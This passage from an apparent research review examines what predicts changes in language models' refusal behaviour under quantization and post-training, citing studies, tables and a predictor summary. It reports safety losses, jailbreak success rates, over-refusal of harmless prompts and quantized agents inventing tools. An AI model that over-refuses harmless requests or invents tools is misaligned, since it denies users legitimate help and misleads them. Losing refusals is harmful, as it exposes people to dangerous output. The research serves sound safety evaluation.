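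Kadadekar's other probes also failed to distinguish dangerous builds, meaning those that kept their quality but lost refusals, from the others. One measured the entropy of the first token, which is how uncertain the model is about how to begin. *Technical Report 146* adds that AWQ raised this entropy and GPTQ lowered it, though both produced dangerous builds. Changes in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, were equally uninformative. Neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but they did so in both dangerous and ordinary builds.

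These failures are only weak evidence that no such probe could work, because 11 quantized builds are too few to detect a moderate relationship. These builds also used different software from their baselines, which may have caused some of the refusal losses, and a probe of the model's activations could not detect that effect.

#### Recognising danger without refusing

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines which words a model's layers are ready to produce just before the reply begins. It scores how well safety-related words separate 313 harmful prompts from 320 harmless ones that sound alarming, then subtracts a penalty if words associated with compliance appear more on the harmful prompts.

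At 4 bits, this combined score fell by 0.088 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.052 in Qwen3-4B and 0.044 in Qwen3-8B. It predicted the wrong direction of change in behaviour each time. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 38.3% to 40.3%, from 70.6% to 72.8% and from 75.4% to 78.9% respectively, and harmful replies did not become more common. Each rise was 11 prompts or fewer, so the rises may be due to chance. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the score can reveal weaknesses that only stronger attacks would expose, but their behavioural test did not include such attacks.

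Their full-precision results suggest why such a score might not predict the direction. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separated harmful from harmless prompts almost equally well internally, but Gemma refused 95.8% of harmful and 14.7% of harmless prompts, while Qwen refused 75.4% and 4.1%. Those rates give fairly similar separations (*d′*) of 2.8 and 2.4, but different thresholds (*c*) of −0.34 and 0.53. The models seem to distinguish the two kinds of prompt about equally well and to differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

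### Changes in how refusals are worded

Kadadekar had more success with the text of the refusals. His *Refusal Template Stability Index* combines changes in four features of refusals: the share that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, the entropy of the openings, and the average length. Builds that lost refusals tended to have more varied openings and longer refusals.

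The index flagged all 10 builds that had lost at least 10 points of refusal with little or no loss of quality, and it put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the weights and the cutoff using those same 45 builds. The result held when he left out each build in turn and recalculated the weights, but the remaining builds included other versions of the same model and other models in the same format, which weakens this check. With only 10 builds to detect, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. A much simpler screen, the change in the share of unique openings, flagged 9 of the 10.

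The index cannot predict direction because it uses the size of each change and discards the sign. It also cannot be calculated before testing, because someone has to run the compressed model on harmful prompts to collect the refusals. They could calculate the refusal rate from the same replies.

### Bit width, text quality, size and family

Fewer bits usually mean a larger change, at least within one family of formats. In Kadadekar's tests, scored by a language-model judge, the largest change in refusal among the GGUF builds was 2.7 points at Q4_K_M, 8.2 at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K. The pattern does not hold across formats. Kaya's mixed format, which stores Qwen2.5-3B at 4.77 bits per weight, raised the model's forced-start compliance by 8.0 points, while MXFP4, at 4.25 bits, lowered it by 0.7 points.

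Likelihood did not order those builds correctly either. MXFP4 lost more than twice as much likelihood on ordinary replies as the mixed format did. In Kadadekar's audit, all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, a pairing would split like this about 97% of the time with six models, so the audit gives no sign of a general rule.

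A better measure of overall disturbance is *total variation*, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Khan and Tiwari cite a study by Almeida Felicio of 802 compressed copies of 19 language models, in which the share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation. Total variation is therefore a useful predictor of churn, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. It is the same whether a model's probability of refusing falls from 60% to 40% or rises from 40% to 60%.

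Model size is a reasonable guide to how much quality a model loses when quantized. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* covers more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and finds that larger models, and models trained on less text, lose less. The evidence is weaker for refusal. Kaya cites work by Park, Kim and Lee in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models when a compliant opening was supplied. Neither size nor family predicts the direction of the change. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, 4-bit compression increased over-refusal in one Qwen2.5 model and reduced it in another.

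When the attention cache is compressed, Per-Channel Reduction may help predict whether finer scales will restore lost refusals, but it does not predict whether over-refusal will rise.

### The original refusal rate

Unbiased noise tends to move refusal rates toward 50%, so the original rate might predict the direction of the change. In a rough test using results from Abbas and colleagues, this rule was right for two of the four models that changed significantly. Of the eight models they tested at 4 bits, these four had a significant change in refusals of harmful prompts, and the rate fell in all of them. The rule correctly predicts a fall for Gemma-3-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, which started above 50%, but wrongly predicts a rise for SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M, which started at 4.8% and 14.4%.

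Quantization may also exaggerate whatever a model already does wrong. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) argues this for AI agents choosing which software tools to call. Models that often make mistakes make many decisions by small margins, and quantization turns more of those decisions into the same mistakes. Gemma-4, for example, already tended to invent plausible tools, and it did so more often after quantization.

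Over-refusal in Kaya's models does not fit this pattern. Qwen3-4B wrongly refused 21.0% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, the most of the three models. At 4 bits its rate fell, while Llama-3.2-3B's lower rate rose. Both comparisons are exploratory, but they don't support the idea that the more cautious model becomes even more cautious.

### Post-training method

Developers can teach refusal in several ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training rewards those that a model of human preferences scores highly. If the method determined a model's refusal threshold and how easily that threshold shifts, knowing the method might help predict the effects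 of later changes.

The training method affects the starting point. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three base models with each of three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a relative of DPO. Each cell gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, then the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
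|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5%, 6.0% | 59.1%, 0.4% | 51.2%, 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8%, 59.6% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 35.3%, 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3%, 42.8% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 36.6%, 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8%, 34.4% | 3.4%, 31.6% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

ORPO had lower rates of both failures than ordinary SFT in all three models. A change of threshold alone could not lower both rates, so ORPO seems to have made the models better at separating harmful from harmless requests. Different training data may explain part of the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues trained the SFT models on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, but ORPO needs paired answers, so they trained the ORPO models on a different set of 11,179 prompts.

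The method alone is still not enough to predict the direction. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained several models with SFT and then with DPO. The table gives refusal rates on more than 12,000 Arabic prompts, along with *d′* and *c* calculated from those rates.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Separation *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
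| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% | 2.3 → 2.3 | −0.27 → −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% | 2.2 → 2.0 | −0.35 → −0.08 |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% | 2.4 → 2.2 | −0.23 → −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.34 → −0.64 |

DPO made Llama refuse more and the other three models refuse less. In Llama and the larger Qwen model, the change was almost purely a change of threshold. The result can also depend on details of the run. In another version of the DPO training, two Llama runs that differed in the nominal order of the data refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts.

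Pretraining also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two copies of a model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then applied the same SFT and DPO to both. One copy got ordinary web text and the other got text chosen for safety. The safety copy lost fewer refusals during DPO, although it had not always refused more before DPO.

DPO does not reliably protect a model from later changes either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model initially gave no harmful answers on one benchmark, but it answered 67.0% of the requests after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples. However, in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a DPO-trained model resisted two kinds of jailbreak better than models protected by steering, both before and after harmless fine-tuning.

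RLHF is the least studied of the three methods in this respect. Nguyen and colleagues left out training in which the model generates new answers as it learns, because each method would then have used different training data. Neither they nor Zbib and colleagues quantized their models, so their results do not show whether 4-bit quantization would shift an SFT model and a DPO model in different directions.

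### The predictors compared

The table rates each predictor on all three tasks. "Direction" means whether the refusal rate rises or falls.

| Predictor | Size of change | Which prompts change | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins in the original model | Partly | Yes | Only the drift expected from unbiased noise | Strong for which prompts, but mostly from decisions other than refusal |
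| Fitted slope and offset | Yes, for rounding | Partly | In principle, through the offset | Moderate for size, weak for direction |
| Movement along the refusal direction | Poorly | Not tested | Slightly better than chance | Weak: two small models |
| Similarity of refusal direction, first-token entropy, calibration | No | Not tested | No | Weak: 11 quantized builds |
| Refusal Template Stability Index | Flags large losses | No | No | Weak: calibrated on the same builds |
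| Internal recognition of danger | No | Not tested | Wrong in three models | Weak: small changes in behaviour |
| Bit width | Roughly, within one family of formats | No | No | Moderate |
| Perplexity or likelihood | Poorly | No | No | Moderate |
| Total variation | Yes, for churn under rounding | No | No | Moderate, but not specific to refusal |
| Model size | Yes for quality, unclear for refusal | No | No | Strong for quality, weak for refusal |
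| Model family | No | No | No | Moderate |
| Original refusal rate | Partly | No | Right in two of four cases | Weak |
| Post-training method | Unclear | No | No | Moderate for the starting point, none for quantization |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Partly | No | Usually | Strong for small open-weight models |
| Per-Channel Reduction (attention cache) | Partly | No | No | Weak |
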